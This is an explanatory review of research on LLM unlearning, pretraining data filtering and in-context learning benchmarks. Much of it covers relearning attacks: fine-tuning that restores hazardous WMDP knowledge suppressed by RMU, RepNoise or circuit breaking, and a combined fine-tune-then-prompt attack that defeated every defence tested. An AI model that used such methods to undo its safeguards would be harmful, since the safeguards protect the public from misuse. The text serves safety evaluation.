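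An ordinary user won't have a list of the suppressed facts. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested what such a user could recover with general background text. They took 15 WMDP questions, had GPT-4 write paragraphs on the subjects from public articles, and used a language model to remove anything that answered the questions. They then fine-tuned unlearned models on these paragraphs for one or two passes and asked them 70 questions without answer options. A GPT-4 grader scored the replies from 1 to 10. Models unlearned by gradient ascent averaged 1.27 before this fine-tuning and 6.2 after it, close to their level before unlearning.

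The grader rewarded relevant answers, so a fluent but wrong reply could have earned some credit, and the filter may have missed a few giveaways. A second experiment by Hu, Fu and colleagues has a better control. They trained a small model on text about ten invented authors, made it forget them, and fine-tuned it on text that mentioned only one book by each. It then recalled titles of the other books in up to 40% of cases, while a copy of the base model trained only on the fine-tuning text never did. Ten authors is a small sample, but nobody could guess these titles, so they must have come from the earlier training.

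Success fell from 40% after 30 steps of fine-tuning to 20% after 60, as the model began to produce titles resembling the one in its training text. Testing only the final model would have missed half of the recovery.

Hu, Fu and colleagues used an artificial setting to study why fine-tuning on one book might bring back another. They trained a model to memorise lists of first names in which "Anthony" was often followed by "Mark", then made it forget both. When they fine-tuned it on text that stopped at "Anthony", it began to add "Mark" again. With seven repetitions of the pair in the original lists, "Mark" returned in 100% of the tests after 17 steps. With three it returned in 23%, and with one it never did. Unlearning had made each name less likely but left the link between them. This may also explain why recovery worked for books by the same author and mostly failed for unrelated birthdays,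 although the two experiments differ in other ways.

BLUR varies how closely the text used for further training relates to the suppressed subject. For WMDP, the closest text was GPT-written background of the kind just described, the middle one was general college biology, and the most distant was Lorem Ipsum, a dummy Latin filler. Hu, Kale and colleagues measured the share of words in the original model's answer that the new answer contained in the same order. This overlap was 12% after unlearning by gradient ascent. Further training raised it to 31% with the closest text, 17% with college biology and 15% with Lorem Ipsum. The three texts ranked the same way with two other unlearning methods.

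The pattern was less regular for facts about famous people. After one method, text about car brands restored slightly more than text about films and celebrities (26% against 25%), and dummy Latin lowered the overlap for all three methods. The overlap can also increase without any recovered fact, because a model that has just read about a subject will use more of that subject's vocabulary. Related text probably helps, but these figures don't show exactly how much.

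Undoing RMU seems to take even less related text. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that fine-tuning on as few as 10 unrelated examples restores most of what RMU suppressed. That makes sense if RMU installs one general switch that almost any training might disturb. The result also depends on the type of test. Hu, Fu and colleagues found it easy to restore an RMU model's multiple-choice answers but couldn't get it to complete sentences about the subject. Relearning also worked better when they knew which layer RMU had altered.

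### Methods that claim to resist relearning

Developers of unlearning methods have responded by training against recovery, but their early claims of robustness have a poor record. Li and colleagues described RMU as robust because neither simple classifiers reading the model's internal activity nor prompt attacks recovered the knowledge, but fine-tuning then recovered it easily. RepNoise adds noise to the representations of harmful text specifically to make the model resist fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger ran the T and V test on a RepNoise model with a wide range of training settings and restored it to the level of the original. They also note that Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) is vulnerable to fine-tuning with small add-on weights, as its own developers showed.

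*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) describes a more drastic method called UNDO, which copies an unlearned model, damages the copy's weights with random noise, and trains the copy to imitate the unlearned model's outputs. The noise is meant to destroy knowledge still stored in the weights, and the copy should not easily regain that knowledge from outputs that don't reveal it. UNDO made models more resistant to relearning WMDP in every configuration tested, and in some experiments it came close to retraining on filtered data. It takes more compute than ordinary unlearning, but adds little for a developer who already plans to train a smaller model on a larger one's outputs.

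A 2026 method starts from an explanation of why relearning is so easy. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, looked at the directions in which a model's representations of the forget set vary. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation, and many texts share them. Unlearning mostly changes the model along these directions, and relearning often reverses more than 90% of that change. Under simplifying assumptions, they derive the share of the change along direction $k$ that $n$ steps of relearning undo:

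$$R_k \approx 1 - e^{-a\,\sigma_k^2\, n}.$$

Here $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction and $a$ is a constant. If a dominant direction has 100 times the variance of a minor one, training that reverses 90% of the change along the dominant direction reverses only about 2% along the minor one. Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), therefore removes the dominant directions when calculating the loss, so that unlearning has to act along the minor ones.

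The best results came from combining methods. MLP Breaking resembles circuit breaking but acts on the parts of the network thought to store facts. CIR, or Collapse of Irrelevant Representations, filters common patterns out of each training update. SAM, or sharpness-aware minimisation, trains the model to withstand the worst small changes to its weights. Xiao and colleagues ran the T and V test on Llama-3.1-8B with each combination. In the table, the first number is accuracy after unlearning and the second is accuracy on V after training on T, both in per cent.

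| Method | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP biology | Historical dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| RMU | 28.7 → 54.6 | 26.7 → 49.8 | 33.0 → 64.3 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7 → 43.3 | 32.2 → 39.5 | 31.7 → 33.7 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 → 37.2 | 22.1 → 29.7 | 32.7 → 39.4 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 26.2 → 28.5 | 25.9 → 31.4 | 26.6 → 36.9 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 → 31.6 | 22.8 → 26.4 | 25.9 → 30.9 |

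The methods in the last two rows improved greatly on RMU, with almost no loss of general knowledge. Much of the gain comes from CIR. SAM alone is a weak defence: when it was added to gradient ascent, the cybersecurity score after relearning was 57.7%, the same as the original model's. But SAM combined with MLP Breaking and CIR gave the lowest cybersecurity score of all, ahead of MCU. The ranking of the best methods is uncertain because V contained only about 41 cybersecurity and 29 biology questions.

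Xiao and colleagues also tried an attack that trains the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's internal activity on T. It fully restored the gradient-ascent model's scores, but the MCU model reached only 29% on cybersecurity and 28% on biology. Anyone who can run this attack already has the original model, so the attack is useful as a check for hidden knowledge. MCU did less well on another model, Qwen3-8B, where the cybersecurity score rose from 29% to 36%. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only relearning, and not prompt-based attacks or compressing the weights to fewer bits, which can also revive suppressed knowledge.

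### Using an unlearned model as a stand-in

Relearning is a valid way to measure what users could do with a particular unlearned model, which is the relevant question for a developer that plans to release the model's weights. If the model scores 55% after fine-tuning, users with the same budget could get it to at least 55%, wherever the knowledge came from.

The result doesn't carry over to a model that never read the text. Suppose fine-tuning on T raises an unlearned model from 29% to 55% on V. A model never trained on either set should stay near 25%, because T contains nothing about V. An evaluator who used the first model as a substitute for the second would wrongly attribute the 26-point gain to facts in T. The same error is harder to detect when the unlearned model is retrained on the full target text, because some of the gain may be real learning. The unlearned model might need only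 a hundred examples where a model that never read the text would need a hundred thousand, because fast recovery measures how much the model retained.

Unlearned models can also mislead in the opposite direction. In the cybersecurity experiments of Xiao and colleagues, RMU alone reduced the model's score on a broad test of general knowledge from 65% to 53%. A model damaged that much may learn a new subject more slowly than an undamaged one. Methods that resist relearning may also block new learning about the subject, not just the return of old knowledge. An experimenter therefore can't tell from low scores on V whether a model has lost the facts or become hard to teach. That would require teaching it V directly and checking whether it learns as fast as a model of the same size that never saw those facts.

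An unlearned model's relearning score is neither a lower nor an upper bound on what a model that never read the text could learn from it, because retained knowledge raises the score and damage from unlearning lowers it. The T and V test can reveal retained knowledge but can't measure the damage. Checking either effect properly requires a model that never read the text, and researchers who have one can run the learning experiment on it directly.

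## Experiments on models trained without the text

To measure what a text adds, researchers can train two models from scratch that differ only in whether their training data includes it. They filter the target text out of the pretraining data, train one model (the *filtered model*) on what remains, and train the other on everything. Both have the same architecture and train on the same number of tokens. Researchers don't alter the filtered model after pretraining, so it has no damage to repair and, if the filter worked, no hidden knowledge of the text to recover.

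The twin also provides a finishing line. Researchers can fine-tune the filtered model on the target text and count how many tokens it needs to do as well as the twin. That amount is the *recovery cost*:

$$R = \min\{n : S(F_n) \ge S(U)\}.$$

Here $U$ is the unfiltered twin, $F_n$ is the filtered model after $n$ tokens of fine-tuning by the best available method, and $S$ is the score the researchers chose. Because $R$ depends on the best method, a run that catches up with $U$ gives an upper bound on $R$, but a run that still lags gives no lower bound.

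Two published studies filtered different subjects and, more importantly, scored their models differently, which may explain why their results look incompatible. In one, filtered models with 6.9 billion parameters still scored below their unfiltered counterpart after 305 million tokens of fine-tuning, while in the other, a filtered model with about 1 billion parameters caught up with its counterpart after 0.10 million.

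### 305 million tokens without catching up

O'Brien and colleagues trained the larger models in two stages, first on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion with a bigger share of scientific papers and practice questions. They filtered the data using a list of 6,178 specialist terms, which a language model had picked out of papers that WMDP's creators labelled as relevant to biological risks. Their strong filter drops every document that contains at least two of these terms. It removed about 8% of documents in the first stage and 9% in the second. Their weak filter does the same in the first stage, but in the second it runs a classifier on the flagged documents and keeps those classified as harmless. It removed 5% of the second-stage documents. In a test that included ordinary web pages, the term list flagged 98% of the relevant documents, but fewer than half of the documents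 it flagged were relevant.

On the robust subset of WMDP-Bio, the unfiltered model scored 43%, the strongly filtered one 35% and the weakly filtered one 34%. O'Brien and colleagues also used a harder format, in which the model rates each of the four answers without seeing the others. In that format the same models scored 36%, 24% and 27%, so filtering reduced scores to about the level of guessing. On a broad test of general knowledge, the models scored within two points of each other. Practice on multiple-choice questions from other subjects raised the scores of the weakly filtered model and the unfiltered model by two points each, so the gap between them doesn't come from unfamiliarity with the format.

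The twin had not learned much of the subject either. By the guessing formula from the earlier example, it could answer about 24% of the questions in the robust subset without guessing, compared with 12% to 14% for the filtered models. To catch up, the filtered models therefore had to learn the answers to roughly another tenth of the questions.

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on about 80,000 passages from the same collection of papers as the exam questions. Training covered each passage twice, over 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Two runs changed all the weights and two trained low-rank adapters. Each run took about 34 chip-hours (17 hours on two chips), compared with about 15,600 for pretraining. In a post on the work, O'Brien and colleagues count a filtered model as resistant if its WMDP-Bio score stays below the unfiltered baseline, and they report resistance up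 to the end of these runs.

That standard allows a good deal of learning, since a model that climbed from 34% to 42% would still count as resistant. The runs show that this method needs more than 305 million tokens, or 0.055% of the number used in pretraining, to close the gap. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks probably exist. In a side experiment, they found that raising the learning rate gradually at the start made fine-tuning slightly more effective.

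They also point out that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, since anyone who can run a hundred can probably run thousands. Good text may be harder to get than compute. WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to create, and an outsider without such a collection would have to assemble one. A budget for raising a model's capability therefore has to include the cost of finding the right documents.

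Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles instead of biology papers gives the clearest evidence that filtering leaves knowledge out of a model rather than hiding it. When O'Brien and colleagues tried this, the filtered models' biology scores didn't change, but models trained on all the text and then subjected to circuit breaking quickly regained their lost scores.

### Removing words instead of documents

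A document filter has to keep or discard a whole page, even if only one paragraph concerns the target subject. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They tried to suppress medicine while preserving biology, a closely related subject, in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters trained on educational web pages.

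Rathi and Radford labelled the tokens using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject. About 600 of the features responded to medicine. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these responded strongly, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated any of them, so that it covered all of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter". Labelling the full pretraining data this way would have taken too much compute, so they trained a small classifier to reproduce the labels.

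The experiments used the labels in two ways. With masking, the model still reads medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them. With removal, a placeholder replaces each medical token, so the model never sees the original.

Rathi and Radford expressed the effect of filtering as the compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as the filtered one. For the 1.8-billion-parameter model, removing tokens had the same effect as dividing the compute by more than 7,000, and removing documents had the same effect as dividing it by about 30. They trained each model on an amount of text proportional to its number of parameters, so training compute grows with the square of that number. The model trained without the tokens therefore predicts medical text as well as an unfiltered model about 84 times smaller, with some 22 million parameters. The model trained without the documents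 predicts it as well as an unfiltered model with about 330 million.

The smallest model in the series had 61 million parameters, which corresponds to a slowdown of only about 900-fold. The 7,000-fold figure probably depends on extending the unfiltered trend to models smaller than any trained for it, so its exact size is uncertain. But the difference between the two kinds of filter is so large that it would remain even if the figure were considerably wrong.

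Question-answering tests also indicated that the filters worked. After some training on answering questions, models with either kind of filter scored near chance on two medical exams. The difference was clearer when they answered common health questions in their own words. One answer described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria", and a language model acting as judge rated the token-filtered models' answers as less correct than the unfiltered model's by a factor of ten or more.

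The slowdown measures how far behind a model is at the end of pretraining, which is different from how much training it needs to catch up. Rathi and Radford measured the training needed by fine-tuning each filtered model on PubMed, a collection of biomedical papers, until it predicted held-out papers as well as its twin. At 1.8 billion parameters, document filtering took about 1.5 times as many tokens to overcome as RMU, masking took 3 times as many, and removal took 13 times as many. Removal therefore took about nine times as many tokens to overcome as document filtering, although their slowdowns differ by a factor of more than 200. Using the 7,000-fold slowdown to estimate the training needed for recovery would greatly overestimate the protection.

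### Training against the removed text

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to make recovery harder by using the documents that a filter had removed. They also targeted medicine and trained on educational web pages, and their filter removed documents making up 20% of the tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most clearly medical of the removed documents. The ordinary steps helped preserve the model's other abilities. The procedure added about 2% to the training compute.

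They then fine-tuned each model on PubMed papers, searching for the learning rate that matched the twin's loss in the fewest tokens. Pretraining used about 20 tokens per parameter for each model, so the number of fine-tuning tokens needed is easy to convert into a share of pretraining.

| Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Recovery cost, filtering only | Recovery cost, filtering and suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
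| 113 million | 2.3 billion | 0.13 million (0.0058%) | 0.39 million (0.017%) |
| 224 million | 4.5 billion | 0.12 million (0.0027%) | 0.47 million (0.010%) |
| 521 million | 10.4 billion | 0.12 million (0.0012%) | 1.58 million (0.015%) |
| 1.03 billion | 20.6 billion | 0.10 million (0.0005%) | 2.09 million (0.010%) |

With filtering alone, the number of fine-tuning tokens needed to recover barely changed while pretraining grew ninefold, so those tokens fell by more than a factor of ten as a share of pretraining. Rathi and Radford also found that larger models needed a smaller share to recover. With suppression added, the share stayed between 0.010% and 0.017%, so it went from 3 times to 20 times the share needed with filtering alone. Even so, fine-tuning the largest model took only about 50 steps.

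Gradient ascent during pretraining raised the effort needed for recovery more than thirteenfold. When Glarou and Jaggi instead applied it to the finished 521-million-parameter filtered model, using the same medical documents, the effort rose by only about 5%. They don't know why the timing mattered so much. Later learning may build on the suppressed state in a way that is hard to reverse, but they did not examine the models' internal representations to check.

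As a side effect, suppression raised the loss on biology questions slightly more than filtering alone did in the largest model (by 0.59 against 0.44). The loss on general text changed little. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model only once, so some of the differences between sizes may be chance. They also used weaker suppression in the largest model to preserve its general abilities, which makes the trend across sizes harder to interpret.

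A twentyfold increase in the fine-tuning needed for recovery is useful to a developer who plans to release weights, but the suppressed model is a poor basis for estimating what a model could learn from text it never read. Before fine-tuning, its loss on PubMed was 8.0 above the twin's, compared with 0.2 for the model that was only filtered. Gradient ascent had trained the suppressed model to predict medical text badly, so part of the fine-tuning went to reversing that training. The model that was only filtered is closer to one that hasn't studied the subject.

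### Why the recovery costs differ

O'Brien and colleagues did not close the gap with 305 million tokens, about 3,000 times the 0.10 million that were enough for Glarou and Jaggi. O'Brien and colleagues counted correct answers to questions, whereas Glarou and Jaggi measured how well the model predicted the text of papers. Glarou and Jaggi also tested their three smaller model sizes on medical questions when each model matched its unfiltered twin on PubMed. The scores below are for the 521-million-parameter models and give the loss on the correct answers minus the unfiltered twin's loss, so zero would mean full recovery.

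| Training | PubMed tokens to match the twin | Gap on medical questions before | Gap on medical questions after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.12 million | 1.37 | 1.54 |
| Token filtering | 0.18 million | 2.64 | 2.34 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.16 million | 5.35 | 1.63 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 1.58 million | 5.33 | 2.32 |

After fine-tuning, the document-filtered model predicted papers as well as its twin did, but it had not caught up at all at answering questions. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, then before fine-tuning the model gave each token of a correct answer about a quarter of the probability that its twin did, and after fine-tuning about a fifth. The two smaller models showed the same pattern. Some of the slight decline may be general disruption, because the gap on non-medical questions also widened, from 0.06 to 0.15. That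 disruption could hide a little medical learning, but not enough to close a gap of 1.4.

This makes sense given how little the model read. Each fine-tuning step used about 41,000 tokens, so the largest filtered model needed only two or three steps and read roughly as many words as a novel contains. That is too little text to learn medicine from, but a model could learn what a biomedical paper looks like. PubMed loss covers every token, including ordinary English, section headings and statistical phrases. The filtered model's loss began only 0.2 above its twin's, and both had trained on web pages, so both could have improved by learning the style of a journal. But only the filtered model was fine-tuned, and its target was the twin's loss without any fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger's recovery rate avoids this problem because the original model gets the same training.

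In the RMU row, fine-tuning cut the gap on questions from 5.35 to 1.63, close to the gap for the model that was only filtered. Fine-tuning on the PubMed papers undid most of the suppression that RMU had added, but it did not teach the model what the filter had removed from its training.

Fine-tuning methods may account for some of the remaining difference between the studies. O'Brien and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00002. Glarou and Jaggi searched many rates, and for the small models they had pretrained with AdamW, a common training algorithm, the fastest rates were 25 to 50 times as high. Large models often need lower rates, so the rate O'Brien and colleagues used may have been suitable. But a more aggressive search might have raised their filtered models' scores further, and nobody has measured by how much.

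The filters probably explain little of the difference in recovery, since O'Brien and colleagues' list caught 98% of relevant documents and Glarou and Jaggi's classifier caught 99%. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on papers from the source of the exam questions, which should have made recovery quicker in their study, but it was slower. The difference in subject could matter more. Medicine is broader than biological risk, and a broad subject shares more vocabulary and background with the text that remains, which could make its papers easier to predict.

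The effect of model size is harder to judge. The amount of training needed to recover what filtering removed hardly changed between 113 million and 1.03 billion parameters, so that trend gives no reason to expect a several-thousandfold increase at 6.9 billion. But the larger models were also trained on about four times as many tokens per parameter, and no study has varied only model size across that range.

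The difference in scoring is therefore probably the main explanation, though the fine-tuning method may also contribute. O'Brien and colleagues have released their models, so other researchers could test this by recording both text loss and exam scores throughout the same run. If the filtered models match the unfiltered model's loss on biology papers within the first few steps but still score lower on the exam questions 10,000 steps later, the difference in scoring would explain the apparent conflict.

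Until then, an evaluator should not use either number as a general estimate of the tokens needed for recovery. Matching text loss takes at most 0.10 million tokens, and matching exam scores by one method takes at least 305 million. The exam scores are more relevant to someone who wants to know what users could get a model to do, although multiple-choice questions are only a rough measure of useful knowledge.

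### What gets past a filter

A filtered model is a good stand-in for one that never read the target text only if the filter caught nearly all of it. Even missing 1% can leave a lot of text in a large dataset. Glarou and Jaggi's filter removed 20% of the tokens, and about 45% of the documents it removed were medical. If medical documents are about as long as the others, the removed ones made up about 9% of the original data. If the filter missed 1% of the medical text, roughly 0.1% of the remaining data was medical. In a pretraining run of 20.6 billion tokens, that would be more than 20 million tokens, over 200 times as many as the model later needed to match its twin on PubMed. This text may have contributed to the model's fast recovery.

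Other traces appear in documents about other subjects. Rathi and Radford's classifier found medical tokens in 77% of the web pages they examined, but their document filter flagged only 18%. At least 59% of the pages would therefore have passed the filter with some medical content. Much of this will be passing mentions or classifier errors, but 37% of pages were more than a tenth medical, about twice as many as the filter would have removed.

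A model can learn from small fragments of text. Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2, a 2019 language model trained on English documents. Some of those documents contained a few words of French, often in a quotation, and GPT-2 showed a basic command of French when suitably prompted. A language may be unusually easy to learn this way, because the same words and grammar recur across fragments and a nearby English sentence often explains the meaning. A laboratory finding reported in one paper would appear in fewer fragments.

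Comparing masking with removal roughly shows how much a model gains from reading words it is never trained to predict. Under masking, medical tokens still helped the model predict the ordinary words around them. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model needed less than a quarter as many tokens to recover after masking as after removal. When Rathi and Radford delayed masking until 40% of the way through pretraining, it became about ten times less effective by their compute measure. Cleaning the data for only the last part of a training run would therefore leave much of the early learning in place.

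Stricter filtering can catch more of these traces. Rathi and Radford found that even a small increase in labelling errors made filtering much less effective, but that lowering the threshold for removal could compensate if the model was large enough. Stricter filtering also removes useful text. About half of the tokens in the documents that their document filter flagged weren't medical. Losing that much harmless background may make the target text harder for a model to learn, so over-filtering makes acquirable capability look too low, whereas leaks make it look too high.

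Even if a filter removed every passage that stated a fact, a model might still be able to work it out from the remaining text. Rathi and Radford cite an experiment by Treutlein and colleagues (2024), who fine-tuned a language model on distances between an unnamed city and known cities. No training example named the city, but the model could afterwards identify it as Paris. It had combined facts from separate examples without being given them together in a prompt. Treutlein and colleagues found the ability unreliable, especially in smaller models and for more complicated patterns.

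The Paris experiment is weaker evidence than it may seem that a model can infer what a filter removes, because the model already knew where Paris was and many examples pointed to the same answer. A withheld scientific finding might leave only a few hints, some of them wrong, and inferring it might require knowledge that the filter had also removed. Still, a filter that looks for documents about a subject isn't designed to catch other text from which a model could infer the missing facts. Rathi and Radford similarly note that their classifier looks for medical content, but some text without any may still improve medical ability.

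The problem is hard to assess using models of the size in these studies. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, but they warn that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few documents the filter missed, or from examples supplied by a search tool.

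## Tests of learning from documents in the prompt

Even if a text is filtered out of pretraining, a user can still paste it into the prompt. This in-context study needs no training run and little technical skill, so it is often the cheapest way to raise what a model can do. How much it adds depends on the task. The model may only have to find an answer that a passage states, or it may have to apply a rule it has just read for the first time, or learn a whole skill from a book, such as translating a language. A model that does well at one of these may do badly at another, so each needs its own test.

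### Finding a stated answer

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their filtered models could use biology text that the filter had kept out of training. They took 1,000 abstracts from the WMDP collection of biology papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions about them. They asked for questions that experts could answer from memory, that other people would find hard, and that anyone could answer easily with the abstract in front of them. Each model took the test both closed-book, seeing only the question, and open-book, seeing the abstract as well.

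The filtered models and the unfiltered model all performed well on the open-book test, which put the relevant text in the prompt. Filtering had removed facts about biology from the training data, but the filtered models could still read English, and the test requires little else. A low score on the closed-book test, which leaves that text out, is therefore weak evidence about what a filtered model can do for someone who has the right paper.

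The open-book score is a lower bound on what the models could learn from a very simple kind of study. The test supplied the right abstract for every question, so the models didn't have to search, and they could often have answered correctly by matching the options to the wording of the passage. They may not have been able to combine findings from several papers or notice when one was wrong.

When O'Brien and colleagues added circuit breaking to the filtered models, the models no longer answered well even with the answer in the prompt. Circuit breaking disrupts the model's processing of biology text wherever the text comes from, whereas filtering affects only what is in the weights. The two defences looked strong together because filtering resists fine-tuning, while circuit breaking is weaker against fine-tuning but makes it harder for the model to use information in the prompt.

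O'Brien and colleagues then combined the attacks by fine-tuning the models and giving them the abstracts afterwards, and none of the defences held. Fine-tuning probably undid the circuit breaking, as even fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles had done in their other experiments, and the models could then read biology normally. The models may also have learned some answers during fine-tuning, if the papers used for it included those the test was based on. A team that tried each attack alone and reported the better score would have set its lower bound too low.

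A filtered model's ability to use documents on subjects left out of its training can also be useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer who keeps the weights on its own servers could connect the model to a database of sensitive papers for trusted users only. Other users would get a model that wasn't trained on the subject and can't access the papers. This restriction doesn't work once the weights are public, because anyone can then supply the papers.

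### Applying new rules

Looking up facts is a small part of what people do with documents. An engineer with a new manual has to follow its procedures in situations the manual never describes. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), from Tencent and Fudan University, built the CL-bench benchmark to test this kind of learning. It has 1,899 tasks based on 500 sets of reading material, called contexts. The input averages about 10,400 tokens and can reach 65,000. Specialists spent around 20 hours on each context and its tasks.

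To stop models from answering from memory, the specialists invented some of the material, such as the laws and court cases of a fictional country. They altered other material, for example by changing a mathematical definition, or chose subjects too obscure or recent for a model to know well. Each context contains everything its tasks require, so a model can't fail because of a bad search. About half of the tasks come in sequences, where later tasks depend on the solutions to earlier ones.

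In February 2026, GPT-5.1 solved the most tasks of the ten models, 23.7%. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 21.1%, and the average was 17.2%. The models did best when the context laid out explicit provisions. GPT-5.1 solved more than 40% of the tasks on legal and regulatory rules, while most models solved fewer than 15% of those on new mathematical systems. The average was 11.8% on the hardest group, which required a model to work out a law from data or act in a simulated environment.

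Applying a document takes more than searching it, as one failure shows. The prompt contained the documentation for a fictional drone delivery system, and the user asked for an urgent delivery of hazardous goods using a command that would skip the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro correctly found that the documentation listed no such command and refused to use it. But the alternative it wrote left out the mandatory airspace request and did not fill in which drone to send or where. The response met two of the four requirements, so it got no credit.

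Dou and colleagues found that, across all ten models, more than half of the failed answers involved ignoring something in the context and at least 60% involved misusing something in it. Many involved both. The stronger models ignored less, but they misused the context about as often as the weaker ones. Letting GPT-5.1 reason for longer raised its score only from 21.2% to 23.7%.

### The effect of all-or-nothing scoring

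The specialists divided each task into yes-or-no requirements, 16.6 on average, and GPT-5.1 graded the answers against them. A model solves a task only if its answer meets every requirement. If a model meets each requirement with probability $p$, independently of the others, its chance of solving a task with $n$ requirements is

$$P(\text{solved}) = p^{\,n}.$$

If each task has 17 requirements, a model that meets 76% of requirements overall would solve about 1% of tasks. It would have to meet 96% to solve half.

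*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, July 2026) includes a study of failures in which GPT-5.1 met 76% of the individual requirements and solved 22.6% of the tasks. Its errors cluster, so some answers fail many requirements and others fail none. If the errors were independent, it would have solved about 1% of the tasks. In 281 answers, it missed exactly one requirement. Counting these as solved would raise its score to about 37%.

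Most of these single misses were failures to meet requirements about how an answer must behave, such as its format, the order of its steps or its handling of special cases. Zhong and colleagues call these requirements specifications and separate them from requirements about what an answer states. Specifications made up 55% of all requirements and 75% of the single misses. Only 23% of all requirements were clearly about content, and the rest were ambiguous. In one example, a model has to find anomalies in a stream of events. It may correctly spot a skipped number and still fail because it leaves out the exact warning label that the context prescribes.

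The user's question gave no hint of about three quarters of these specifications, but nearly all of them could be traced to the context. When Zhong and colleagues prompted GPT-5.1 to list what a valid answer must satisfy, its lists covered 94% of the specifications that the graders used. Zhong and colleagues also tried twelve other methods, most of which searched the context or had the model check its work. Only two scored above the plain prompt, both by less than one point.

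Their own method has the model write such a list, draft an answer, check the draft against the list and repair it. This raised the score from 22.6% to 28.1%. When the model used a list written for a different task, it scored below the plain prompt, so the gain came from the list's content and not just from the extra computation. The method is a form of elicitation because it adds no text about the subject. Its success means that GPT-5.1 could score well above the original 23.7% with the same documents.

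Grading errors can raise or lower scores. In checks by Dou and colleagues, two other models agreed with GPT-5.1's grading more than 90% of the time, and human reviewers of 100 answers judged it more than 90% accurate. Under all-or-nothing scoring, if a grader wrongly rejected 1% of the requirements that an answer met, a perfect answer to a task with 17 requirements would fail about 16% of the time. If the grader wrongly accepted requirements, some answers that should narrowly fail would pass.

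The scoring rule also complicates the test that Dou and colleagues used to show that their tasks depend on the context. With the context removed, a model solved less than 1% of the tasks, so it could rarely complete a whole task from memory. But this result understates what the model knew. Without the context it could not know about a prescribed warning label, so it would have failed even on a subject it understood perfectly. Comparing scores on only the content requirements, with and without the context, would better estimate how much knowledge the documents supplied.

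Strict scoring is more appropriate when software carries out the procedure automatically, because one missing step can ruin it. A person who reads the answer can add a missing label or notice that the drone has no destination, so a strict score understates what some users could achieve with the model. The share of requirements met overstates what they could achieve when an essential item is missing.

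### How far the scores have moved

The published gains on CL-bench in 2026 are modest, and several come from using the same models better. In *From Context to Skills* (April 2026), Si, Zhao and colleagues had a model study each context before seeing the benchmark's tasks. One copy wrote practice tasks about the context, a second attempted them and a third graded the attempts. Further copies turned the failures into notes, which the model later read along with the context. The notes raised the share of tasks solved from 21.1% to 25.8% for GPT-5.1 and from 18.2% to 21.4% for GPT-5.2.

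The practice tasks tend to become more extreme over time, and the notes can then fit unusual cases at the expense of ordinary ones. Si and colleagues therefore retest earlier versions of the notes on both easy and hard tasks and keep the version that does best on both. A user who took the latest notes might get a worse result despite running more rounds of practice.

Zhong and colleagues reached 28.1% in July, 4.4 points above the best score from February. Part of that difference depends on the starting point, because the three teams measured GPT-5.1 at 21.1%, 22.6% and 23.7% without any special method. *ContextGuard* (2026), another attempt to improve scores, uses a different grader and judges each requirement repeatedly, and it cautions against comparing its results directly with the original ones. Tencent claimed "solid gains" in context learning for *Hy3 preview*, a model released in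 April.

Newer benchmarks in the same style have also produced low scores. *CL-bench Life* (2026) replaces manuals and rulebooks with material such as group conversations and personal records. The best of ten models solved 19.3% of its 405 tasks, and the average was 13.8%. *CLBench-V* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses documents with images, tables and maps, and tests separately how well models locate evidence, apply new information and learn new knowledge. The best overall score among six models was 0.28 out of 1. The model that did best at locating evidence and learning new knowledge was not the best at applying new information, which is a reason to report the three scores separately.

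Models available at the end of 2026 could exceed all of these numbers. GPT-5.1, which produced the 28.1% result, is several generations old, and a test of learning from a game's rulebook shows how quickly such results can go out of date.

### Learning a language from a grammar book

Kalamang, a language of Indonesia, has so little text online that a model can learn almost nothing about it in pretraining. But linguists have described it in a grammar book, so translating it is a good test of whether a model can build a skill from reference material. Tanzer and colleagues (2023) introduced this test, called Machine Translation from One Book. For each sentence to be translated, they gave the model dictionary entries for similar words, a few translated sentences and extracts from the grammar. The context windows of the time were too small for the whole book.

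*Back to School* (Hus and Anastasopoulos, 2024) repeated the test with GPT-4 Turbo, whose 128,000-token window could hold a full grammar, and added 15 other languages. It measured translation quality with chrF++, which gives a score of up to 100 based on how closely short sequences of letters and words in the model's translation match those in a human one. The results for Kalamang were as follows.

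| Material in the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1 | 11.3 |
| Dictionary entries | 27.1 | 18.7 |
| Dictionary entries and example sentences | 41.9 | 27.6 |
| Dictionary entries, example sentences and grammar book | 37.3 | 34.8 |

The model learned something from the prompt, since it could hardly translate into Kalamang without it. But all of the gain in that direction came from the words and example sentences, and adding the grammar lowered the score by 4.6 points. For 12 of the 16 languages, translation from English also scored highest with words and sentences and no grammar book.

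The grammar book seemed to help more with translation into English. For Kalamang, it added 7.2 points, slightly less than the 8.9 added by the example sentences. That gain doesn't prove that the model understood the explanations, because a grammar book also contains translated examples. To find out which helped, an experimenter would have to test a model with the book's examples alone and with its explanations alone.

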